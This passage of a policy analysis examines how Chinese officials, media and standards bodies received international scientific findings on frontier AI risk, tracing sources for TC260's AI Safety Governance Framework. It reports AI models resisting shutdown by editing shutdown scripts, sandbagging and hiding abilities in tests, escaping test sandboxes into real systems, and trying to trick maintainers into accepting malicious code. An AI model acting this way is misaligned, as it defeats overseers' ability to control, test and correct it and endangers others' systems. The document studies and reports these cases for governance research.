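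Chinese and Western opinion overlap on both sides of the argument. Yao's view on loss of control is closer to Bengio's than Dietterich's is. CAICT's preference for dealing with present-day problems first would be familiar to many of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed.

### The same few people

The joint documents cannot show how common a view is, because organisers choose whom to invite and people choose whether to join. Some people also take part in several of them. Yao and Xue, for instance, signed the Shanghai statement and contributed to the Singapore Consensus, and on the Western side Bengio has a leading role in almost all of them.

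We can infer almost nothing about the share of Chinese scientists who consider loss of control a serious danger from the number or prestige of the 22 Chinese contributors to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. If China had 2,000 senior AI researchers, for example, and only 5% of them held that view, that would be 100 people, more than four times the number of contributors. The contributor list could look exactly the same if 80% held it.

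Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, compiled remarks by technical and policy leaders in both countries and found that experts in each feared AGI and systems that escape human control. This shows that such concern exists on both sides, but not how common it is, since people rarely make speeches about a risk that does not worry them.

Much of the English-language evidence about Chinese views also passes through two organisations involved in the joint work. One, Concordia AI, employs Kwan Yee Ng, who helped write the Report. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement, and Concordia then described the meeting as reflecting "a growing consensus" among leading experts. Concordia also acts as a go-between. Maxwell (2026), in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*, reports that its staff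 briefed OpenAI employees in San Francisco in October 2026.

The other organisation is the Carnegie Endowment. Its web page for the Report by Bengio and colleagues lists two of its fellows, Scott Singer and Jane Munga, as authors. Singer also led the main study of CnAISDA. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted when it published the study that little had been publicly reported about the network. Foreign readers often have no second source to compare with the study.

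There is no sign that either organisation has invented or hidden anything. Concordia has reported evidence that does not fit with growing agreement, including CAICT's low ranking of loss of control, and it called Chinese companies' accounts of their safety practices generic. Bias is more likely in what the two organisations choose to cover, because an organisation that promotes dialogue on frontier risk will naturally notice the people who talk about it. Outside observers, such as Graylin and Lee, report less concern in companies and ministries. Even they are not entirely separate, since Triolo had been a panellist at Concordia's discussion of its 2025 report.

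The selection problem greatly weakens any claim about what Chinese AI researchers in general believe. It matters much less for the claim that some scientists with access to China's leaders take extreme risk seriously, because that claim depends on who the scientists are, not how many others agree with them. It also does not affect the content of the research papers, which anyone can read and try to reproduce.

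People outside the usual group have also voiced concern. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 and had not previously spoken in public about frontier risk. Concordia AI reports that Zheng warned that July that AI in charge of its own training could go beyond what people can predict or control. Li Yan, who directs a technology institute at a leading national security think tank, warned of loss of control in an interview in which Li also sharply criticized American policy, so Li is unlikely to have raised the danger to please Western scientists.

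Employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek also joined Chinese legal scholars in suggesting "a more cautious approach" to frontier models in a 2025 article in *Science*, because open-source models could be misused. They still defended China's lighter treatment of open-source developers, so they were concerned about extreme risk but disagreed with many Western safety researchers about the remedy. Concordia AI covered both this article and Li's interview for its English readers, but the originals are public, and readers of Chinese can check Li's words directly.

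## How have Chinese officials and media received the International AI Safety Report?

Chinese officials and media have said very little about the Report. No ministry or regulator appears to have publicly endorsed, cited or criticised either full edition, and the most detailed article about it in the state press is in English. Officials and state newspapers do discuss the dangers the Report covers, including loss of control, but they tend to draw on the United Nations, Chinese research or incidents at American companies. The Foreign Ministry replied within two days when American company leaders called for slower AI development in September 2026.

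### Ministries and regulators

The Chinese government's clearest official act has been to keep Zeng Yi on the Report's Expert Advisory Panel since the panel began. Governments do not approve the Report, so no Chinese ministry has had to decide publicly whether to accept its findings, whereas the government did have to decide publicly whether to endorse the Bletchley Declaration.

Concordia AI would probably have publicised any ministry reaction to the first edition, since Ng was one of the writers. The headline topics of Concordia AI's newsletter for January to March 2025 include a top official's warning about unchecked competition in AI and plans for standards on frontier risk, but no official response to the Report.

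The first edition also came out at a bad time. It was published on 29 January 2025, Lunar New Year's Day, when Chinese government offices and most newsrooms were on holiday or thinly staffed. DeepSeek's cheap chatbot dominated AI news that week. Carrier Management (2025), an American magazine for insurers, presented the Report as rare cooperation between two countries fighting for supremacy in AI. The holiday cannot explain the silence about the second edition, which appeared about two weeks before Lunar New Year the following year.

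Officials have been much more open about the risks themselves. On 17 July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, compiled such statements to show that China is willing to cooperate, so its selection leans that way. But Xi was speaking in public as head of state. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* gives the speech's title as "Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance", which puts fairness between countries first.

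### State media

The only substantial article in the state press is *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026), which China Daily published on 14 February 2026. Xu reported from Washington on a seminar about the Report at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank.

Much of the article concerns China's standing. Xu reported that China produced 24.2% of the world's notable AI models in 2024, and that models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI helped narrow the gap with the leading closed models to less than a year in some cases. Xu also wrote that the Report "highlighted" the AI Safety Governance Framework and the voluntary commitments of 17 Chinese companies.

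Xu's article quotes the Report's most awkward finding for those companies, a warning that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release and that users can easily remove its safeguards. Stephen Casper, one of the Report's writers, told the seminar that the main bottlenecks for open models included risk management and governance. But a few lines later, Xu listed the Chinese open-weight models as signs of progress without connecting them to the warning.

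Xu left out most of the specific dangers. Bengio and colleagues had found that 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools had potential for misuse, and that AI agents had reached the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions. Xu did not mention either finding, the problem of models that recognise tests, or loss of control, and mentioned catastrophic risk only when describing the Bletchley Declaration. Some of these gaps may be because Xu mainly followed the seminar's speakers, one of whom was there to talk about safeguards.

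Xu, a reporter in Washington, also did not mention that the United States had refused to back the 2026 edition. State media often contrast China's support for international cooperation with American withdrawals, so this omission makes it less likely that the article was part of a campaign to claim the Report for China. The article listed China among the countries that had nominated or supported experts, but named no Chinese contributor.

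China Daily publishes in English, largely for foreigners, so the article is weak evidence of what Chinese readers learned. No major Chinese-language state outlet seems to have covered either edition at similar length, though older Chinese news pages are hard to search and an article may well have been missed.

State media treated the UN Scientific Panel's preliminary report quite differently from the International AI Safety Report. Xinhua covered the UN report in English and Chinese within about a day of its release on 1 July 2026. Its Chinese article said that the gap between fast-growing capabilities and effective risk management could have catastrophic consequences, and that governments might act too late if they waited for conclusive evidence. The International AI Safety Report makes a similar argument about waiting for evidence, so Chinese readers received one of its main points through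 coverage of the UN report.

Xinhua's Chinese article was milder than its English one. The English version included Bengio's warning about catastrophic harm and a reference to "growing evidence of deceptive AI behavior". The Chinese version quoted only the UN Secretary-General, who spoke about benefits as well as harms. An editor may simply have preferred the better-known speaker.

By the summer, loss of control was also appearing in the Chinese-language press. *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (Wang and Gao, 2026), from the state broadcaster CCTV, covered a safety forum at the Shanghai conference on 19 July. One of the forum's three themes was how to respond when AI agents get out of control, and participants released five pieces of work, including emergency plans and technical tools. The coverage was short and promotional, and did not describe the researchers' findings.

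Guangming Daily, a state newspaper with an educated readership, went into far more detail in August. In *当AI开始“越界”，国际社会如何扎紧安全藩篱*, Cao (2026) described how models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had gone beyond their limits during security tests, in OpenAI's case by breaking out of a closed test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Cao also reported tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, a model tried to trick a software project's maintainers into accepting malicious code.

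Cao took this evidence seriously but did not present it as proof of an approaching disaster. Shao Pengming of Shenzhen Technology University told the paper that the important issue was that AI's ability to act alone had crossed a new threshold and safety systems had fallen behind, not whether AI had suddenly escaped control. Cao also quoted a computer scientist at Imperial College London, who pointed out that OpenAI's warning about its model's hacking skills also served as an advertisement.

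British government evidence is therefore acceptable in a Chinese state newspaper, which counts against the idea that editors avoid the Report because Britain runs its secretariat. But all the failures Cao describes were in American models. That story is easier for a Chinese editor to publish than coverage of a Report that also discusses weaknesses in Chinese open-weight models.

### Universities and think tanks

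Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance discussed the 2026 edition on 24 February. Liu and Yuan (2026), in *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*, called the report a comprehensive summary by more than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations. They asked whether the world had become safer since the 2025 edition or faced "an even more complex and evolving landscape". The centre's English page briefly introduces the report and links to the Chinese article on WeChat, the messaging and publishing app. The page lists the EU, the OECD and the UN among the participants but does not mention that China nominated a panel member.

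Liu and Yuan are research assistants, so their article is not an institutional endorsement. CGAIG's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) came out five days after the UN document, whereas the centre took about three weeks to respond to the Report. The Lunar New Year holiday fell within those three weeks, so the difference in speed is weak evidence of what the centre values. The piece on the UN panel also stressed that the UN document's authors came from all five of the UN's regional groups, which is better evidence of the centre's priorities.

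Tsinghua has publicised warnings from scientists who advise the Report. In May 2026 its Institute for AI Industry Research, which Ya-Qin Zhang founded, published *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). It describes the fifth International Dialogue on AI Safety, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April, where Bengio, Andrew Yao, Zhang and others warned that groups with little technical skill could gain some state-level cyberattack methods within a year. The statement is more alarming than most of the Report, and the institute put it on its Chinese-language website under the three scientists' names. Zhang also co-founded the dialogues, so the institute has an obvious reason to promote them.

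Britain expected panel members to promote the Report at home, but the clearest public work by Zeng, the Chinese member, promotes a role for the UN instead. According to AI Safety in China, the World Internet Conference report that Zeng co-led in November 2025 proposed a UN-centred framework for managing frontier risk. The CAC organises that conference.

### Commercial media and the Chinese translation

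The only official Chinese translation covers just the executive summary of the report's first edition. The UK government published it on 18 February 2025, nearly three weeks after the English text. It also released the summary in Arabic, French, Russian and Spanish, the other official UN languages, so Chinese readers got the same treatment as other large language groups. No Chinese government body seems to have translated either edition.

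The Report has received little attention in commercial technology media. Fxbaogao, a Chinese report-sharing platform, carries the English text of the 2026 edition as *2026年国际人工智能安全报告* and wrongly names the British government as its author. A reader who relies on that label would take the Report for a foreign government's position paper and would not expect Chinese scientists to be involved.

Technology journalists in China publish much of their work on WeChat, where foreign search engines find little of it, so there could be much more commercial coverage than these traces suggest.

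### What the silence could mean

The ministries may have stayed silent out of caution. Other governments could quote a ministry's praise for the Report when asking China to restrict open-weight models, while criticism would embarrass the ministry's own nominee. A ministry can avoid both problems and keep its seat by saying nothing.

Chinese officials may also be indifferent to the Report. It recommends no policies, and CAICT already cites Western experiments directly, so officials could be using the same evidence without caring who summarised it.

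The third explanation, a preference for UN processes, has the most direct support. Xinhua and the Fudan centre both responded promptly to the UN panel, and Zeng's proposal puts the UN at the centre. The comparison is imperfect because the panel published its report days before a meeting of governments in Geneva, which made it more newsworthy than an ordinary publication. Even so, the preference seems too strong for news value alone to explain. In October 2026, *AI“越界”？* (2026), in the overseas edition of the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, also approached AI guardrails through debates in the General Assembly and the Security Council.

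Like Beijing, Washington has been officially silent on the Report. The United States withheld its support from the 2026 edition and gave no public reason. The American newsletter *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (Equitable Futures, 2026) treated this as a refusal to join the leading assessment of AI risk while China and others backed it. The two capitals differ more in what happens outside government. A think tank in Washington held a public seminar where the Report's writers answered questions, and China Daily's story came from that event. No similar event in China seems to have received much attention.

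### The Foreign Ministry's reply of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months unless researchers agreed to slow down, and argued that any agreement would need China's cooperation. He also called for the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, saying that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a "grave danger".

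Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded on the Monday. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), Guo said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served no one's interest and that all countries should promote open and inclusive development. Guo did not address the prediction about AI agents.

It is unclear which part of the essay Guo was rejecting. Xinhua presented the remarks as a response to Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, who had all called for a slowdown that weekend. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the question was only about Amodei's essay. If so, Guo may have been objecting mostly to the chip restrictions. "Fear-mongering" could refer to fear of AI or to fear of China.

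The state-run Global Times was more explicit. Its editorial that Sunday said the essay appeared to be about AI security but was "packed with containment provisions targeting China". Relations were already tense because American security agencies had days earlier accused Chinese developers of copying the abilities of American models, and China's Commerce Ministry had called the accusation groundless.

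At the same time, Chinese officials were accepting warnings about AI. The Associated Press noted that the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. This and Xi's July speech are good evidence that Beijing separates the claim that AI is dangerous from proposals that would hold back Chinese companies. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, interprets the reply the same way, arguing that Beijing wants an equal role when countries set standards.

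The separation is not complete, because many Chinese policymakers also doubt that AI is as hard to manage as Amodei thinks. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. Xiao Qian, a deputy head of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, told Guangming Daily that in the age of AI "not developing is itself the greatest insecurity", while also warning against neglecting safety. Someone with this view could oppose a slowdown even if it applied equally to American and Chinese companies.

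President Trump also dismissed the calls for a slowdown the day before Guo spoke, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", so opposition to one was not distinctively Chinese. Beijing's particular difficulty was being asked to cooperate while subject to chip controls. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that if the United States wanted China's help on frontier safety while restricting its access to computing power, Beijing would naturally ask what that cooperation would look like.

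## Do the shared findings appear in China's AI Safety Governance Framework?

Version 3.0 of the Framework, which TC260 released on 14 September 2026, covers most of the dangers that the Report describes. It is much harder to show that the drafters took them from the Report or the Singapore Consensus. For most passages, they had a more readily available source, such as Party statements, Chinese research or incidents that American companies had disclosed. The case for scientific influence is strongest for an entry on loss of control in version 1.0 and a call in version 3.0 for common rules on catastrophic risk. Even these more likely came from articles and statements that Chinese scientists had signed.

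### Who writes the Framework

TC260 drafts the Framework under the guidance of the CAC. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official release notice, names two CAC bodies that worked on 3.0, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the Data and Technology Support Centre. Other research institutes and companies also took part, as they had for version 2.0, according to Lin's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025). TC260 publishes 3.0 in Chinese and English in one document, so it expects foreign readers as well as Chinese companies.

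The Framework's stated purpose is to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles that Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The Framework's official origin is therefore older than the Report. The English text of 1.0, reproduced in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), adds the aim of promoting consensus among governments, companies and international organisations.

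Ng's *AI Policy in China* sorts Chinese AI policy into layers that run from binding regulations to voluntary standards, and the Framework is at the voluntary end. But companies have reasons to read it closely. In the China Daily interview *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, called it a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise products. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* treats the yearly updates as the CAC's way of keeping its influence over the subject.

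The Framework also guides the writing of standards. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes version 2.0 as a standards roadmap. TC260 first names a risk, then plans and drafts standards for it in separate steps, so a risk named in the Framework may not lead to a standard. Version 1.0 covered loss of control in September 2024, and TC260's draft plan of January 2025 proposed standards on it. But China's first national standards on AI security, finalized later in 2025, addressed current harms and left out frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. TC260 moved faster on emergencies, issuing a guideline on responding to AI incidents a week after version 2.0, according to Concordia AI.

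### What changed between 1.0 and 3.0

According to Wen, the framework's scope widened over its three versions. Version 1.0 dealt with flaws in AI itself and risks in its use, 2.0 added wider effects, such as those on jobs and ethics, and 3.0 concentrates on AI agents. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, says 2.0 moved from a static list of risks to managing them throughout a system's life.

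| Danger | 1.0 (9 September 2024) | 2.0 (15 September 2025) | 3.0 (14 September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future risk: AI that gathers resources, copies itself and competes with people for control | Still a future risk, but now with a principle of its own on prevention | The principle stays; agents that go out of control are a prominent risk now |
| Weapons misuse | AI could help non-experts with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and help design cyberweapons | The same danger, described as losing control of weapons knowledge | On cyberweapons: attackers could build autonomous ones and spread them |
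| Open-weight models | Flaws in a reused model can spread to products built on it | Misuse of open models becomes a main concern | Users can remove safeguards; developers cannot repair every copy |
| Deception during testing | Not listed | Not listed as a separate risk | Models may deceive testers and hide their abilities |
| Self-improving AI | Self-copying only | A sudden leap in intelligence, as a future possibility | A self-accelerating trend that has already appeared |

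The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI is moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks and that models are beginning to optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond what people can foresee and control. The wording is cautious, but earlier versions had placed such a development in the future.

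The list of model risks has a new entry on behaviour that departs from expectations. To finish a task, a model may break rules, take permissions or outside resources without authorisation, and get around safeguards. It may also deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

A box beside the entry describes three kinds of incident, which TC260 credits only to "industry reports". Some models refused users' orders to shut down, and altered or disabled the shutdown script to keep running. Others noticed that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done to get a better assessment. In the third kind, models trying to raise their test scores broke out of an isolated environment and into real systems. TC260 names no company, country or date. It concludes that such behaviour could defeat safety limits and human intervention,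 and makes AI tests less reliable.

A second box covers cyberattacks that models carry out by themselves. In research and tests, advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks, broken out of test environments and connected to outside networks. TC260 warns that an agent pursuing a legitimate task could form the intention to attack on its own. In February, Bengio's team knew of no real attack of this kind.

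The document's opening principles cover catastrophic risk. TC260 wants active research into "consensus rules" for dealing with it and prompt action against threats to human survival. The fifth principle is that AI must always remain under human control.

### How to trace influence

Four kinds of evidence could connect these passages to the shared documents: similar wording, people who worked on both, timing, and citations.

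Similar wording is useful evidence that the Framework's drafters used the Report only if the wording is distinctive. If a passage had a 90% chance of appearing if the drafters used the Report and an 80% chance if they did not, finding it should raise a reader's estimate that they used it from 50% to only about 53%. If the wording were so unusual that the chances were 30% and 3%, the estimate should rise to about 91%. Most of the Framework's language about AI dangers is common. For example, Gruetzemacher (2026), an American researcher who adopts the Report's definition of loss of control, lists scheming, deception and resistance to shutdown as behaviours that recent research has shown, a list that any well-read drafter could have compiled.

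Exact matches are rarer still because the only official Chinese translation is of the first edition's executive summary. An apparent match can mislead, because TC260 also uses *shikong*, the Chinese term for loss of control, for a single robot that malfunctions within a group.

Overlap in personnel shows that someone had the chance to pass on an idea, but not that the drafters adopted it. Neither of the two drafting bodies named in Xinhua's notice has staff among the contributors to the 2026 Report or the 2026 Singapore Consensus. There is an indirect link through Zeng Yi, the Chinese member of the Report's panel. In 2025 he co-led a World Internet Conference report whose contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Cyber Security Association of China, an industry body that the CAC supervises. He had therefore worked with people close to the regulator less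 than a year before version 3.0.

Timing can rule out a source but cannot prove that the drafters used one. Citations would be the best evidence, but the Framework contains almost none. Its preface refers to its own earlier versions, and its box on incidents credits unnamed reports. This is normal for a Chinese policy text and does not mean that the drafters ignored foreign work. Chinese analysts cite the Report when the format allows it. One group did so in an essay on talks with the United States, which Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) summarises.

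The table sets four passages from 3.0 beside the nearest statements in the shared documents.

| Framework 3.0 | Nearest statement in the Report or the Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|
| Models may deceive testers and hide their real abilities | Report: models increasingly recognise tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release |
| Users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and developers cannot repair every copy | Report: nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and users can easily remove its safeguards |
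| AI shows a self-accelerating trend that may outrun human foresight and control | Singapore Consensus: AI companies use AI to write code and check safety |
| Research is needed into consensus rules on catastrophic risk | Singapore Consensus: rivals would gain from agreed thresholds for unacceptable risk |

### Where the passages probably came from

The entry on loss of control in version 1.0 has the clearest link to Chinese scientists. Four months earlier, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan were among the co-authors, and Tsinghua published a Chinese translation. Like version 1.0, the article describes systems that acquire resources and copy themselves. The interim edition of the Report came out the same month as the article,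 but the article is more likely to have influenced version 1.0 because its three Chinese co-authors had access to policymakers.

In version 1.0 of the Framework, TC260 also warned that AI might become self-aware. This idea seems to come from Chinese sources rather than the shared findings, since CAICT takes it seriously but the Report's definition of loss of control leaves it out. The demand for human control is also older than any of the shared documents. It was already in the ethical norms that Xue's committee wrote for the science ministry in 2021. The drafters probably combined the scientists' warning with ideas that were already familiar in China.

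The passages on shutdown and hidden abilities in 3.0 are close to the Report in substance. The Report and the 2026 Singapore Consensus, where Bengio and colleagues devote a section to assessing loss-of-control risk, both treat models' ability to recognize tests as a serious problem. But the incidents in 3.0 seem to come from other sources. The shutdown script case resembles the experiment on OpenAI's o3 model that CAICT described in January 2026, a month before the Report's second edition. The Report cannot be the source for the break-ins to outside systems, because OpenAI disclosed its models' intrusion into Hugging Face only in July. In *智能体“越狱”，风险如何防范？*, an article from the Shanghai news outlet The Paper, Hu and Qin (2026) write that Anthropic and Meta reported similar events that summer, and that some of these cases happened partly because companies had left test environments connected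 to the internet by mistake. TC260's box also mentions faulty configurations.

The American disclosures explain almost all of this passage, and the earlier work on test recognition and deception at Fudan University and Shanghai AI Laboratory could explain the rest. The Report may have helped make the subject respectable, but the passage would probably look the same without it.

The headline of *美国AI频频翻车，智能体自主攻击隐患浮上水面* (2026), on the state news portal China.com.cn, had presented the summer's incidents as repeated failures of American AI. TC260 used more neutral language, writing only of "individual models", which treats the behaviour as a problem with the technology that Chinese developers could also face.

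Framework 2.0 matches the Report most closely on open models. Both state that users can remove safeguards and that developers cannot undo a release. The timing is also consistent with the Report having influenced the Framework, since 2.0 raised the misuse of open models eight months after the Report's first full edition. However, these points may have come from Chinese sources. The Chinese companies that build open models know their weaknesses well, and companies helped draft both versions of the Framework. CAICT's tests had also exposed weak safeguards in Chinese coding models.

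TC260 also adds its own list of the faults of closed models, immediately before those of open ones. It says that the makers of closed models set the rules alone, that outsiders cannot easily audit the models, and that users cannot adjust them. Most leading closed models are American. Bengio's team could agree with some of these criticisms, but listing the faults of closed and open models together suits a country whose companies specialise in open release. The Report may have influenced this passage, but a drafter with contacts in the industry would not have needed it.

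Domestic and international sources are about equally plausible for the Framework's warning about self-accelerating improvement. Concordia AI reports that a Shanghai forum in July 2026, two months before version 3.0, covered recursive self-improvement. Its speakers included Bengio, Xue and Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Laboratory. But the closest wording comes from Zheng Nanning, who warned in July 2025 about AI in charge of its own training and paired prediction with control, much as TC260's preface does. This comparison relies on an English summary of Zheng's remarks, so it is suggestive at best.

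Chinese scholars were also writing about more distant dangers. *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang et al., 2026), a Fudan University report on the risks of superintelligence, came out the same month as the forum. One of its expert advisers, Fan Kefeng, works at the state electronics standards institute, which houses TC260's secretariat. This gives the Fudan report a closer link to TC260 than any contributor to the Report has.

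Scientific influence on Framework 3.0 is most plausible in its rules on catastrophic risk. The Report makes no policy recommendations, so it could have supplied the evidence for these rules but not the proposal. The Singapore Consensus, with its agreed thresholds, is closer to the rules. The Shanghai statement of July 2025 is closer still, since in it Yao, Xue, Fu Ying and others asked countries to commit to verifiable limits on AI behaviour. CnAISDA had also called for early-warning thresholds at its launch. These people have far better access to officials than a writer of the Report does.

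Scientists did not need to introduce the word "catastrophic" in 2026, because the Chinese government had already accepted it when it signed the Bletchley Declaration. Party scholars were also thinking about disaster on their own. *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (Weng 2025), by a doctoral student at the Central Party School, uses the idea of an AI "Chernobyl" to argue for safety thresholds, worst-case planning and spare capacity in case something fails. However, the idea of common international rules fits the scientists' statements better than it fits Weng's article, which is mainly about how China should design its own institutions.

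### The Party's wording

Party directives explain more of the Framework's wording than any scientific source does. The fifth principle in 3.0 calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Parts of this list appeared earlier in the summary of the Politburo's April 2025 study session and in Xi's Shanghai speech of 17 July 2026, which also dealt with loss of control. TC260 is a state committee, so it very likely adopted Xi's language two months later.

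The preface shows the same pattern. It opens by claiming that AI innovation has entered an unprecedentedly active period, and it promises answers to four "questions of the times" without explaining what they are. Drafters usually leave out such explanations when they expect readers to recognise an official formula. Yicai's business news page *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) includes a teaser with almost the same opening phrase, for an editorial dated 19 July, two days after Xi's speech.

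This does not rule out scientific influence, because scientists may have shaped what the Party says. Zheng spoke to the Politburo, and Xue advises the State Council. If the leadership took up their warnings and passed them to TC260 as a directive, the Framework would contain a scientific idea in Party language, and comparing the wording would trace the idea only to the Party. The briefings that could settle this are not public. Xi's speech is the immediate source for the principle on human control, but it remains uncertain where the idea in the speech came from.

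### What has no counterpart in the shared documents

TC260 calls promoting AI innovation "the first priority" and treats risk prevention as what makes innovation possible. It recommends regulatory sandboxes, where companies can experiment with new products under supervision. The Report takes no position on how to weigh growth against safety. The scientists who signed the Shanghai statement want developers to provide assurances of safety before they go ahead, and the Framework is closer to the industry's position than to theirs.

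TC260 and Bengio's team both describe attackers who trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Bengio's team worries mainly that the model will then help with something like a cyberattack. TC260's example of the harm is "illegal information", which in China includes banned political content. TC260 also blames unsuitable training data for producing "illegal information" and for spoiling the alignment of a model's values. A technique that makes safeguards harder to break would help prevent both harms, so the two sides can share the research while disagreeing about what the safeguards should block.

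In its list of supply-chain risks, TC260 accuses "individual countries", clearly meaning the United States, of using technological monopolies and export controls to cut off chips, software, tools and services. Supply chains were a category in version 1.0, according to a summary by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners. The entry has some connection to safety, because a sudden loss of software updates could make a system less secure. But TC260 is mainly concerned with the danger to China's AI industry, and no equivalent accusation could have stayed in a document that American scientists also signed.

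Officials presenting 3.0 also emphasized different parts of it from those that interest foreign safety researchers. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre highlighted weaknesses in compliance testing, in areas such as contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and regular checks on safeguards. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system of company self-assessments, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. In the broadcast comments, neither discussed models that resist shutdown or improve themselves. They were speaking to a general audience, but their choice of subjects suggests that the drafters' everyday work is closer to CAICT's compliance testing than to the Report.

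### Convergence or borrowed vocabulary

Sheehan and Singer see the Framework as evidence that Chinese experts are increasingly concerned about frontier risk, especially from open models and loss of control. In a December 2024 report that drew openly on foreign practice, CAICT had already concluded that views of AI risk were converging worldwide. Tsinghua CISS, whose founding chair is Fu Ying, sees a consensus emerging in China like the one among American laboratory leaders, citing public remarks on advanced AI by the chief executive of DeepSeek and a co-founder of Z.ai. CAICT and CISS are both Chinese institutions with an interest in dialogue, so their agreement is weaker evidence than Sheehan and Singer's assessment.

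Sceptics look at whether action follows the framework's wording. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, noted that CAICT's safety benchmark included topics such as "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity", but its published update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* finds people in the Chinese industry mostly occupied with chip restrictions, content rules and registering their models. Geopolitechs also judges, in its article on 2.0, that academic debate has had limited influence on policy. Critics of talks with Beijing expect it to use engagement as cover for complaints about export controls. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports this view alongside evidence that China has become more attentive to AI risks.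 Those critics will recognise such a complaint in the supply-chain entry in 3.0.

The view that the Framework only borrows international vocabulary fits version 1.0 better than 3.0. In 2024 the entry on loss of control was a short passage about a distant future, and the standards that followed did not address it. By 2026 TC260 was describing specific kinds of incident within about two months of their disclosure, and it had added a nine-page appendix on managing agent risks. Drafters who only wanted to sound international would not have needed that much detail. But the detail is also useful to a regulator worried mainly about products that delete files or leak data, so it doesn't prove that TC260 shares the Report's concern about the most extreme outcomes.

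An analyst in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* says Chinese leaders see frontier risk as something they need to think through, but "they haven't made up their mind". This fits the Framework well, since version 3.0 asks for research into rules on catastrophic risk without proposing any, and for vigilance about self-improving AI without defining a limit. TC260's next standards will be a better test of its intentions. China was preparing a broad set of them in November 2026, partly in response to fears that AI could escape human control, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of press reports that gives no completion date.

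## Has scientific agreement changed rules, company practice or talks between governments?

Scientific agreement has led to very little binding change. As of early December 2026, no Chinese rule required developers to test a model for frontier risk before releasing it. Some Chinese companies had delayed a release or weakened a model for safety reasons, and China and the United States had agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. The models' hacking skills and that summer's break-ins explain most of these steps better than the shared assessments do.

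Scientists' findings can cause a decision, be cited to justify one made for other reasons, or play no part. They are a cause if officials or managers would have decided differently without them. Justification is easier to find because the findings are cited. Good evidence that findings caused a decision would be a requirement that scientists had proposed and that incidents, commercial interests and Party directives cannot explain.

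### Rules in China

China has no general AI law, which would be the natural place for a duty to test. The legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft is public, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. The State Council called for faster progress in its 2026 plan, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. In April 2026, two articles in state media argued that conditions were "not ripe" and that a unified law would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

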